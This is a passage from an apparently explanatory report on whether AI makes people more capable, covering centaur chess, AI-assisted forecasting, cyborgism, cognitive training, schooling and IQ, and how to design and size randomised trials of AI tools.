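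Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found a positive joint advantage when the AI explained its answers and people later learned whether those answers were right, but a negative one when people got explanations without this feedback. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can't learn which explanations to distrust unless they find out whether the answers were right.

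### Chess teams

Chess provides the longest record of people and computers working together. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he helped start a form of chess in which players could consult a computer during the game. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls beating Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but drawing 3–3 when both used computers, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

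In 2005, an online chess tournament let teams use any mixture of people and computers. This format is called freestyle chess, and the teams are called centaurs. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that weak players with machines and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even strong players with machines and a worse process. Many advocates of joint work with AI now cite this result.

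One tournament can't show how much the people added. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* looked at all eight tournaments in the series, held from 2005 to 2008, and compared 850 team performances with about as many by computers alone. It judged the moves using Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices. But the teams did slightly worse than the computers when the paper ranked performances by the size of their errors. The computers that beat them on this measure came mostly from one series of matches, where they had more time to think than the teams. So people probably did add something in those years, but less than the legend suggests.

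According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the people on these teams mostly decided which program to trust when several disagreed. This takes the same skill as choosing in the tax example, except that here the choice is between programs. As the programs became stronger, people could no longer choose well enough to help. Programs that work on different principles still disagree, so choosing between them can still be useful, but another program now makes the choice.

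Human help remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview linked to a database that the company released around 2018, still presents the study of openings as joint work by player and program. More recently, players in the correspondence world championship that began in 2022 drew 126 games and won none. If some of them had still been improving much on their programs' play, they should have won occasionally. But a perfectly played game is probably a draw, so there may be nothing left for players to add.

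### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to ordinary professional judgment, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions in November 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The participants with this assistant made errors 24% smaller than those of a comparison group, which had an older chatbot that was told not to give forecasts.

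A third group had an assistant that the researchers told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. When asked directly about the refugees, it gave a figure nearly six times too high. Yet its users made errors 28% smaller than the comparison group's. Perhaps they ignored its most extreme numbers and used the rest, or any discussion of a specific number helped. One unusual question, about Bitcoin, also affected the result a good deal. With that question excluded, the better assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

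People showed these gains while using an assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues asked both assistants for their own forecasts but didn't test whether people with an assistant forecast better than the assistant alone.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared a combination with its parts. They asked 20 AI models, 346 managers and three investors to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the final results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

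| Forecaster | Correlation with the results |
|---|---|
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Best AI model | 0.74 |
| Best investor and best model combined | 0.67 |
| Two best-performing AI models combined | 0.77 |

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding a person's judgment to a better machine's makes the result worse. But they used a formula to combine the investor's ranking with the model's after both were finished, so the investor never saw the model's reasoning or decided when to overrule it. They also identified the best model only after the projects had closed, whereas a company would have had to choose one beforehand. When they repeated the test on other projects, the models' order changed considerably. If a company had picked a weaker model, the investor might have improved its results.

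AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer detect a difference between several AI systems and superforecasters on its benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, and people took third and fourth.

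The July result depends on forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024, which the institute adjusted statistically to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a two-year-old baseline can't show who would win today. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because it was a live contest. However, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top forecasters already use AI for research, so the Cup didn't compare machines with unaided people.

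Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. This has some mathematical support, because two equally good forecasters who make different mistakes are well placed to help each other. A minority of the people in Ming's pilot study managed something like this with a model. But if AI keeps improving, people and AI won't stay equally good for long. People may keep an advantage for longer on questions about what would happen if someone adopted a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in late 2026 researchers still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions, though they had no good recent measurement.

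### Benchmarks for people and AI together

Most AI benchmarks score a model working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often score people and AI working together, which they call centaur evaluation. They think developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that test AI alone push the industry towards replacing people.

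Testing models without the people who will use them can also pick the wrong model. Suppose model A checks 90 of 100 tax returns correctly, and its mistakes follow no visible pattern. Model B gets only 88 right, but all 12 of its mistakes are among the 20 returns with handwritten receipts. A trainee who takes over those 20 and gets 16 right brings the total to 96. With model A, she wouldn't know which returns to take over, so the firm would do better with B even though A scores higher on its own.

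The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt is a fellow, suggests reporting how much computing and how many minutes of human time went into each result. This would be especially informative if the benchmark included a test with no human time, because a joint score alone could make a model look like a good partner when it had done all the work. If a model scores 90 alone, 94 with five minutes of a person's time and 94 with twenty, only the first five minutes improved the score. If it scores 90 in all three tests, the person added nothing to the score.

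Such benchmarks cost more than automated ones and are harder to repeat, because groups of people differ. The lab also says that no existing simulation of a person is realistic enough to replace real participants. If a benchmark takes six months to run, the developer may have already replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

### Cyborgism

In 2023, Nicholas Kees-Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed a much closer way of working with AI, which they called cyborgism. They meant it for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Others hoped to hand much of this research to AI assistants. Kees-Dupuis and janus worried that an assistant capable of independent research would need to be able to pursue goals over long periods, which they thought would make it dangerous.

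Cyborgism is a proposal to use base models instead. Developers have trained these models only to continue a text, not yet to act as chatbots. A base model can imitate almost any style or line of thought, but it has no stable aim and so drifts off the subject. In cyborgism, the person keeps it on the subject by supplying the aim.

She does this with a program such as Loom, which janus built. She writes the beginning of a text, and the model produces several continuations. She picks a promising one, perhaps edits it, and asks for several more from that point. The text grows into a branching tree, and she can return to an earlier branch when a later one goes wrong. Her choosing among the model's options resembles Ashby's idea of intelligence as selection. Kees-Dupuis and janus say that with practice she learns to predict what the model will write, and can steer it almost as part of her own thinking.

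The most common objection is that the person becomes the bottleneck. If the model offers eight continuations of 100 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute needs a little over three minutes to read them all, and she keeps only one. At that rate, a 3,000-word essay takes about an hour and a half of reading, even if the model writes instantly. Because reading takes most of the time, a faster model would hardly help, as Amdahl's law predicts. A commenter on the proposal said he would be very surprised if it sped up research by even 50%, and expected researchers who relied on autonomous agents to overtake those who didn't. One defender of cyborgism conceded that this would probably happen eventually, but thought people could make a lot of progress before then.

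If Kees-Dupuis and janus are right about the danger of autonomous agents, their method could still be the better choice despite being slower. But its slowness limits how long it can compete, and most developers have since put their effort into agents.

The person also probably doesn't do all the steering. She chooses among texts the model has written, so the model influences which directions she can take, and after several hours she may have picked up its habits without noticing. Kees-Dupuis and janus acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Janus, who had spent hundreds of hours with language models, wrote that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, though janus had learned a lot from it about how such models behave. To find out whether cyborgism works, someone would have to give similar researchers the same problems, with some using Loom, some an ordinary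 chatbot and some neither, and have judges compare the results without knowing which tool each researcher had used.

### How long a joint advantage lasts

In chess, people went from useful partners to unnecessary ones within about two decades of Kasparov's first match with computers. Other fields may change faster or slower, but the same arithmetic applies. Once a program scores 98 and a person 70, the person can add only 1.4 points by choosing perfectly between their answers, and will probably lose more than that through mistaken choices. A joint advantage measured with one model is therefore weak evidence that there will be one with the next.

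The arithmetic assumes that both of them answer the same question from the same information. People can contribute more where that isn't so.

People may know something that nobody has given the AI, such as the reason for the café's milk bill. Csaszar and colleagues gave everyone the same summaries, so people had no such knowledge to add, and they suggest that people could help most by framing the question and gathering the information beforehand. But local knowledge stays valuable only while the AI lacks it. If the trainee types what she learned on the phone into the program, it can use that information too, and in time it may be able to make the phone call itself.

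People also decide what counts as a good result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of sales forecasts in a bakery chain, where the most accurate forecasts did not necessarily produce the best results for the business. A baker may prefer throwing away some bread to having empty shelves at five o'clock. An AI system can follow that preference, but somebody has to state it and notice when it changes. This work is valuable but takes far less time than forecasting every day's sales. The paper also describes a large trial in shops, where fully automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecasts were short-term.

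Accountability can be a good reason to keep a person involved even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. A client may want a named adviser who can explain a decision and be sued if it is negligent. A firm that keeps an adviser for this reason should say so, instead of claiming that she catches mistakes. She also needs enough time and knowledge to refuse to sign, or she will take the blame for decisions she never really made.

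### What to measure

To show a joint advantage, a proposer should test people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same kind of cases, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The advantage must be larger than chance would explain.

The tax firm can also track this during ordinary work by saving the program's answer before the trainee sees it. Once the correct answers are known, the firm counts how many of the program's wrong answers she corrected and how many right ones she changed to wrong ones.

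| Out of 100 returns | Program alone | Corrected by trainee | Spoiled by trainee | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| Newer model | 90 | 3 | 5 | 88 |

These counts show what went wrong as well as the total. If trainees change many of the program's right answers to wrong ones, the firm could let them overrule it only on the kinds of return where they have a good record. If they correct very few wrong answers, either the program makes few mistakes or the trainees aren't looking for them.

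A person has become a formality if the result would be the same without her. She approves nearly everything and spends no longer on difficult tax returns than on easy ones. But a careful adviser working with an excellent program would also approve nearly everything, so the firm should occasionally mix in returns that the program is known to have got wrong. If a trainee approves ten of these in a row, she is signing off on returns without using her own judgment.

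## Raising general mental ability

A trainee who has become good at catching a tax program's mistakes may be no better at anything else. The most ambitious claim for AI is that it will make her better at most kinds of unfamiliar problems, such as learning a language or following a scientific argument, even when she has no AI to help. Psychologists would call this a rise in general ability. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* includes Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence as a broad capability for making sense of our surroundings, distinct from "book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts".

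### How psychologists infer general ability

Psychologists can't measure general ability directly, so they infer it from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* (Sala and Gobet, 2019) describes a standard model with three levels. The lowest level is scores on particular tests. The middle level is broad abilities, such as short-term memory, processing speed and reasoning about new problems, each inferred from a group of tests whose scores correlate especially strongly. The top level is general ability, which is whatever all the tests have in common.

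Suppose scores on vocabulary, reasoning and memory tests correlate with general ability at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with general ability, so vocabulary and reasoning correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists observe only the correlations between tests, and use them to estimate how strongly each test correlates with general ability.

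The next table uses those figures to compare the predicted effect of raising general ability by half a standard deviation with the effect of practising only the memory test.

| Test | Correlation with general ability | Gain if general ability rises by 0.5 | Gain from practising the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 0.7 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Memory | 0.6 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
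| Average | | +0.35 | +0.35 |

An IQ score combines several tests, so it can go up when a person has improved at all of them or at only one. The average can rise by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher has to look at the separate scores to tell them apart.

Practice on a single test can greatly improve performance on that test. *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change* (von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues, 2022) describes a man known as S.F., who after two years of practice could repeat 79 digits from memory, up from 7. S.F. was a runner and had learned to group the digits into running times he already knew. His memory for strings of letters didn't improve, because he couldn't group letters that way.

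### Cognitive training

Cognitive training means practising mental tasks in the hope of improving the abilities behind them. Most of the research concerns working memory, because people with more of it tend to reason better. That correlation doesn't show that increasing someone's working memory would improve their reasoning. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, but surgery to lengthen someone's legs doesn't lengthen their arms.

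Sala and Gobet reviewed the evidence on working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and commercial brain-training games. People got better at what they practised and sometimes at similar tasks. On tests of general ability, the results depended mainly on what the comparison group did. Training often seemed to help a little when the comparison group did nothing, but the benefit of working-memory and music training fell to about zero when that group did some other activity. People who have just spent a month on exercises expect to improve and may try harder on the final test. A comparison group with its own activity has similar expectations.

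Chess players and musicians score higher than other people on many mental tests, but this is probably because able people are more likely to take up these activities and persist with them. Sala and Gobet cite a study of twins in which those who had trained in music had the same IQ as those who had not. There is less evidence on chess lessons, since Sala and Gobet found only four studies that compared chess with another activity.

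Some researchers who develop training programmes think this verdict is too harsh, because programmes, tests and participants vary so much that a poor average could hide some programmes that work. However, *Cognitive training* (Gobet and Sala, 2023) reports that the overall effect on tasks unlike those trained is zero, with little or no real variation between types of training.

Von Bastian and colleagues found little evidence that cognitive training increases capacity, which is how much a mind can handle, but substantial evidence that it improves efficiency, which is how well a mind uses the capacity it has. The improvements in efficiency usually come from strategies that suit only some tasks. A few benefits do seem to reach everyday life. One analysis found that driving improved by 0.36 standard deviations after exercises in processing visual information quickly.

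Training studies rarely have more than 30 people in each group. A study of that size would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about half the time. One negative study therefore proves little, but reviews that combine many of them are strong evidence against large gains in general ability from this kind of training. A typical programme lasts only 3 to 20 hours, so the reviews are weaker evidence about the effects of years of practice.

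Many programmes already make their tasks harder as people improve, without using AI. A developer who proposes using AI to adapt the exercises to each person would therefore have to say what else it adds. It might, for example, act as a coach that teaches strategies and helps people work out where each one applies. Von Bastian and colleagues cite a programme that encouraged people to try their strategies in different contexts and improved their performance on unpractised tasks. An AI coach would be worth testing as a way of teaching skills, even if it left general ability unchanged.

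### The case against Lumosity

Lumos Labs sold Lumosity, a set of 40 brain-training games, for $14.95 a month to $299.95 for life. It told customers that playing for 10 to 15 minutes a few times a week could help them reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had also promised better performance at school and work and protection against dementia, and had claimed that scientific studies proved these benefits.

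In January 2016, Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million to settle the case. The order imposed a $50 million judgment, which the FTC suspended because of the company's finances. Before making further claims about performance in real life, the company must have "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC also accused it of failing to disclose that it had collected some customer testimonials through contests with prizes that included an iPad.

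The FTC objected that the company lacked evidence for its claims, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. The settlement therefore didn't establish that the games do nothing. Researchers disagreed at the time. The Associated Press's *Lumosity to pay $2M to settle deceptive ad allegations* (2016) reports that in 2014 more than 70 of them signed a statement criticising the industry's "frequently exaggerated" marketing, though Sala and Gobet note that a second open letter defended brain training. The makers of an AI product that "makes you smarter" would also need evidence for that claim, and improvement at the product's own exercises would not be enough.

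### Schooling

School is the best-supported way of raising intelligence test scores. People with more education score higher, but able children also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people that tried to separate the effect of education from this tendency. The studies used three kinds of comparison.

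| Who the studies compared | IQ points per extra year of education | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar scores on an earlier test who then had more or less education | 1.2 | The earlier test may have missed differences between them |
| People who had to stay at school longer after a change in the law and people who did not | 2.1 | The estimate is imprecise and applies only to those who would otherwise have left |
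| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | No study had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood |

Norway provides an example of the second comparison. Between 1955 and 1972, it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some areas earlier than in others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men who took a test at 19, when they entered military service. Each extra year of school added about 3.7 points to their scores.

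The lowest estimate may still be too high. Suppose two children both score 100 at age 12, but one was ill that day. He is more able than his score suggests, and so more likely to go to university and to score well later. A study that treats the children as equally able will attribute his higher later score to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines this problem and raises the question of whether higher education has any effect on intelligence at all.

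Schooling could also raise scores without raising general ability. In the studies of starting dates, an extra year added 6.2 points on tests of things schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, but only 3.8 on other tests. Most studies reported scores on separate tests rather than a measure of what the tests had in common, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether general ability had changed. In 2015, Ritchie and two other colleagues had studied Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. Those with more education had improved on particular tests, but not in the pattern that a rise in general ability would produce.

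If an AI tutor helps pupils learn more in a year, it might raise their intelligence scores as extra schooling does. The tutoring trials don't show this, because they tested what pupils had learned about the subject, not their intelligence. Even a gain of 5 points would take a year of school, or around a thousand hours of lessons, so a few minutes a day with an app seems unlikely to do as much.

### An experiment with ChatGPT

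In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) tested whether using AI changes people's scores on standard intelligence tests. They randomly assigned 30 adults aged 18 to 45 to do exercises with or without ChatGPT. The exercises included a crossword, arithmetic and logic problems, trivia and a reading task. Participants did two sessions of 30 to 60 minutes a week for four weeks. People with ChatGPT could use it however they liked, and nobody recorded what they asked.

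Everyone took four parts of a standard adult intelligence test, without using AI, before and after the four weeks. They had to spot what was missing from pictures, do arithmetic in their heads, explain how two words were alike, and define words.

While they had access to ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group did better on several exercises, including the crossword and the trivia. Their scores on the intelligence test changed no differently from the other group's. Both groups improved at the pictures and the arithmetic, probably because they had seen the same questions within the previous seven weeks. If Benítez and colleagues had tested only the ChatGPT users, they might have concluded that ChatGPT had improved the users' mental arithmetic.

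The experiment was far too small to detect a modest effect. With 15 people in each group, a comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. Taking earlier scores into account could have reduced that to about 10 points, if people's first and second scores correlated at 0.8. But a year of school adds only 1 to 5 points. To detect a 3-point difference from final scores alone, Benítez and colleagues would have needed about 400 people in each group.

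The paper acknowledges its small sample and describes itself as a pilot study, but it also concludes that "AI optimizes how we perform, not how we think". The results don't support such a definite conclusion. The paper also has an unexplained discrepancy in its number of participants. It gives the comparison group's average age as 26.63, which is impossible for 15 people with ages in whole years but possible for 16, and its statistical tests also imply 31 participants. One extra person would hardly change the conclusion.

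There was also no good reason to expect a gain, because a person who lets ChatGPT fill in a crossword gets less mental exercise than someone who does it alone. A loss was more plausible, and the experiment could have missed a modest loss as easily as a modest gain.

### Whether offloading could lower basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that basic abilities such as working memory and attention may be hard to damage for the same reason they are hard to improve. People lose skills when they stop practising them, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done. But if weeks of deliberate training barely change someone's working memory, handing some work to a chatbot may not change it much either.

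That reassuring conclusion doesn't quite follow. Extra vitamin C does little for someone who already gets enough, but going without it causes scurvy. Similarly, ordinary life may already give people all the mental exercise their basic abilities can benefit from, so that more makes no difference but much less would do harm. A better reason for optimism is that someone who uses AI at work still has conversations, cooks dinner and finds her way around town, all of which use memory and attention.

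Cash and colleagues note one exception, that schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly. They also note that nobody knows what happens when people hand work to AI for years or start in early childhood. If children gain from school because it makes them concentrate and reason, those who let AI do their schoolwork could miss some of that gain, and an office worker's results over four weeks can't show whether they do.

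### Biological and neural methods

AI could also raise general ability indirectly, by helping scientists develop methods that change the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, want such methods so that people can work out how to make AI safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book, they argue that people somewhat more able than Einstein might succeed because they would be better at noticing when they were fooling themselves. This is a guess, since there are no known people of that ability to study. Greater ability may not prevent self-deception, as some very able scientists have defended wrong theories for decades.

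They write that AI focused on biotechnology "might also help accelerate the work", but call the outcome very uncertain. What AI could do depends on the method.

| Method | Where AI might help | What it can't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing the genes of embryos | Estimating which genetic variants matter and designing safer editing tools | Pregnancy, and the years a child takes to grow up and learn a profession |
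| Editing genes in adult brains | Designing ways to deliver the edits to brain cells | Trials long enough to reveal slow damage |
| Connecting brains to computers or to each other | Interpreting brain signals and designing electrodes | Recovery from surgery and the time people need to learn to use the connection |
| Drugs that change how brain cells develop or signal | Suggesting molecules to test | Trials that follow people for years |

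Supporters of the genetic route expect larger gains from it than from any other route. Current genetic scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, so they correlate with it at √0.12, or about 0.35. If scientists could produce an embryo whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the resulting person's IQ might be about 3.5 standard deviations above average, a gain of roughly 50 points. This calculation assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people still holds at scores far higher than anyone has ever had. Part of the correlation also reflects the homes in which children with high scores grow up, which editing an embryo would not provide. Scientists also don't yet know how to put an edited cell into the chemical state it needs to develop into a healthy baby.

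The other methods have different obstacles. Editing an adult's genes comes too late to affect how the brain grew. Present brain implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and supporters guess that a large gain in problem-solving would need more than a million. One supporter's comparison of all these methods includes a table of estimated gains, but he or she labels the numbers as made up, so the table is not a reliable basis for choosing between them.

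Evolution also gives a reason to expect side effects. If a simple change would have made our ancestors more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have spread through natural selection. Some drawbacks, such as needing more food, may no longer matter, but others might appear only after years. Even with AI, researchers can't safely skip the years of follow-up needed to detect them.

Amdahl's law applies here as it does to office work. Suppose the embryo route needs ten years of research, five years of safety trials and 25 years for the children to grow up and train as scientists. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 40 years to 31.

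Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is slow. They say enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on AI safety, so companies would have to stop developing more powerful AI first. Their answer to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* is "No". They are also sceptical that brain implants will soon let people download knowledge, because a screen already gets information into the brain quickly, and the hard part is connecting it to what the person knows and believes. Someone who doesn't expect companies to stop has little reason to rely on enhanced humans for AI safety, though better treatments for brain injury or dementia could justify some of the same research.

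### What to measure

To show that a programme has raised general ability, a proposer should have people take many different tests without AI, both before the programme and some months after it ends. The tests should include at least two for each broad ability, and none should resemble the training. The comparison group should spend the same amount of time on an activity that its members expect to help them just as much. If general ability has risen, users will gain more than the comparison group on nearly all the tests, with the largest gains on the tests that correlate most strongly with general ability.

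Suppose a company offers the tax firm an AI coach that sets trainees daily number puzzles. The firm could pool its trainees with those of other firms to make the trial large enough, and test them on vocabulary, mental rotation of shapes, recall of stories and reasoning with diagrams. It could also give everyone a week to learn an unfamiliar subject, such as shipping law, and see who learned more, since an employer would care more about that than about the test scores.

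If the coached trainees get much better at number puzzles and slightly better at mental arithmetic, but improve no more than the other trainees on stories, shapes and shipping law, the coach has given them practice at one kind of test. If both groups improve equally on everything, they have probably just become used to the tests.

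## Designing the test

A proposer who has stated a claim precisely still has to collect evidence that could refute it. This usually means a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool. She has to choose what to compare the tool with, assign people to groups, decide when to test them, and commit to a rule for judging the result. Mistakes at any of these steps tend to show up in the data, but by then it is usually too late to correct them.

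### Choosing what to compare

Suppose the tax firm tests its checking program under four conditions.

| Condition | Returns judged correctly out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Trainees with a printed checklist and no AI | 55 |
| Trainees with an ordinary chatbot | 72 |
| Trainees with the program | 75 |
| The program alone | 70 |

Trainees do 20 points better with the program than without AI. They would have done 17 points better with a chatbot that the firm may already pay for, so the specialised program adds only 3 points. If the test had not included a chatbot group, the firm would have credited the program with all 20.

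Testing the program alone costs very little because it requires no trainees. The chatbot group and the checklist group each need as many people as the program's group. A firm that can afford only one of these two comparison groups should choose the one that matches what its trainees will do if it doesn't buy the program.

It is hard to keep participants from using AI when they are supposed to work without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that people who know each other may share information. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) allowed programmers to use AI on some tasks and not on others. They checked 54 screen recordings of tasks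 where AI was not allowed and found that programmers had used it in three.

If a quarter of the checklist group secretly used something that raised their scores by 20 points, a true gain of 20 points would look like 15. The firm might notice because the group would do much better on take-home work than in supervised tests.

### Randomising

Keen trainees may be more likely to choose the program, so the firm should assign it at random after trainees have agreed to take part and sat a first test. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in qualities that nobody has thought to measure. To reduce the risk that one group starts out stronger by chance, the firm can rank trainees by their first score, pair them off down the list, and toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the program.

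Becker and colleagues randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the programmers' estimates, made beforehand, suggested that those tasks happened to be somewhat harder. Adjusting for these estimates reduced the difference to 19%.

One study of 16 programmers randomised tasks rather than people. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between programmers mattered less, and 16 people were enough for a usable result. But this design can't measure the retained gain, because nobody spends the whole period without AI. It can even make a loss of skill look like a gain from AI. If using AI weakens people's skills, their tasks without AI will take longer, and AI will seem to save more time. To measure what people can do without the tool, a proposer has to randomise people, or whole classes or teams.

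### Measuring with and without the tool

The firm should test the program's users once with the program and then three times without it: on the same day, a month later, and finally on unfamiliar tasks, such as charity accounts. The comparison groups should take the same tests at the same times. The next table shows how to interpret the program group's scores relative to the checklist group's.

| With the program | Same day, without it | A month later, without it | Unfamiliar tasks, without it | Likely explanation |
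|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Same | Same | The program helped only while people had it |
| Higher | Higher | Same | Same | People learned something and then forgot it |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Same | They learned a skill that is limited to familiar returns |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | They learned something that transfers |
| Higher | Lower | Same | Same | They made less effort just after losing the program, or a month's practice restored their skill |
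| Higher | Lower | Lower | Same or lower | They lost skill or missed the chance to learn it |

Liu and colleagues stopped after the second test, so their experiments can't distinguish between the last two rows.

People need a reason to try when they work without the program. The firm should tell them in advance that they will lose access to it, and reward correct answers in every test. It also shouldn't add too many tests, because a trainee who works without the program every week for the trial gets practice that she wouldn't get in ordinary use, which could hide a loss of skill.

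### Fixing the outcome and the failure threshold

The partner has already set a date for the test and a rule for what counts as failure. Before seeing any results, she should also write down one main outcome and give the whole plan to someone outside the firm. If she looks at 20 independent outcomes that the program doesn't affect, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will seem statistically significant at the 5% level. Readers should be suspicious if her final report emphasises a different outcome from the one she wrote down.

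A test should measure an outcome that AI can't increase without improving the work. Becker and colleagues had programmers define each task before learning whether they could use AI, then measured how long the task took. AI tools slowed the programmers down. But when programmers could use AI, they also wrote 47% more code relative to the time they had expected to need, though this difference could have been due to chance. A researcher who counted lines of code might therefore have reported a large gain.

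Researchers often call the outcome "uplift", but that word is too vague for a plan. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next, which needn't involve any people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also calls uplift poorly defined, but argues against testing for it with a single yes-or-no question. It recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour, since regulators and designers don't currently need one unambiguous answer. That is reasonable for exploratory research, but the tax firm has to decide whether to buy the program. It can base that decision on the main outcome and use its other observations to suggest claims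 for the next trial.

The rule also has to cover unclear results. Suppose the partner requires a gain of 10 points and measures 12, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19. If she hasn't decided beforehand whether the best estimate is enough or the whole range must be above 10, she can pick whichever gives the answer she wants.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people a test needs depends on d, the smallest difference that matters, measured in standard deviations. The average score of n people varies by chance, with a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. The difference between the averages of two groups of n people has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations.

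By convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no true difference. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

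Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

If trainees' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the firm needs these numbers:

| Difference in points | d | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 392 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 697 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. The partner can test for her 10-point gain with 63 trainees in each group. To be confident that trainees lose no more than 3 points when the program is off, she needs 697 in each group, even if the true loss is zero. She would need as many to detect the program's 3-point advantage over the chatbot. Few firms have that many trainees, so she would have to join with other firms or accept a larger possible loss.

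A trial that is too small can mislead even when it finds an effect. With 63 people in each group and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the result will be significant only about one time in five. The measured difference has to be at least 0.35 to be significant, so any significant gain will be at least 75% too large. This is one reason impressive results from small trials often shrink when somebody repeats the trial.

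Testing trainees at the start reduces the number needed, because their first scores account for part of the variation between people. If first and final scores correlate at r, the firm can multiply n by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces 392 to 200. The formula assumes that everyone finishes. A firm that expects a fifth of the trainees to leave needs to start with 79 in each group to finish with 63.

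### Classes and teams

Pupils in the same class share a teacher and copy each other's methods. If half of them have an AI tutor, the other half will soon hear what it said. Researchers therefore often assign whole classes to one condition, as Bastani and colleagues did. But 25 pupils in one class provide less information than 25 from different classes, because a good teacher or a disrupted lesson affects all of them. The number of pupils has to rise by this factor:

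1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of pupils in each class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The number of people needed in each group rises from 63 to 215, or nine full classes, in the first trial, and from 392 to 1,333, or 54 classes, in the second.

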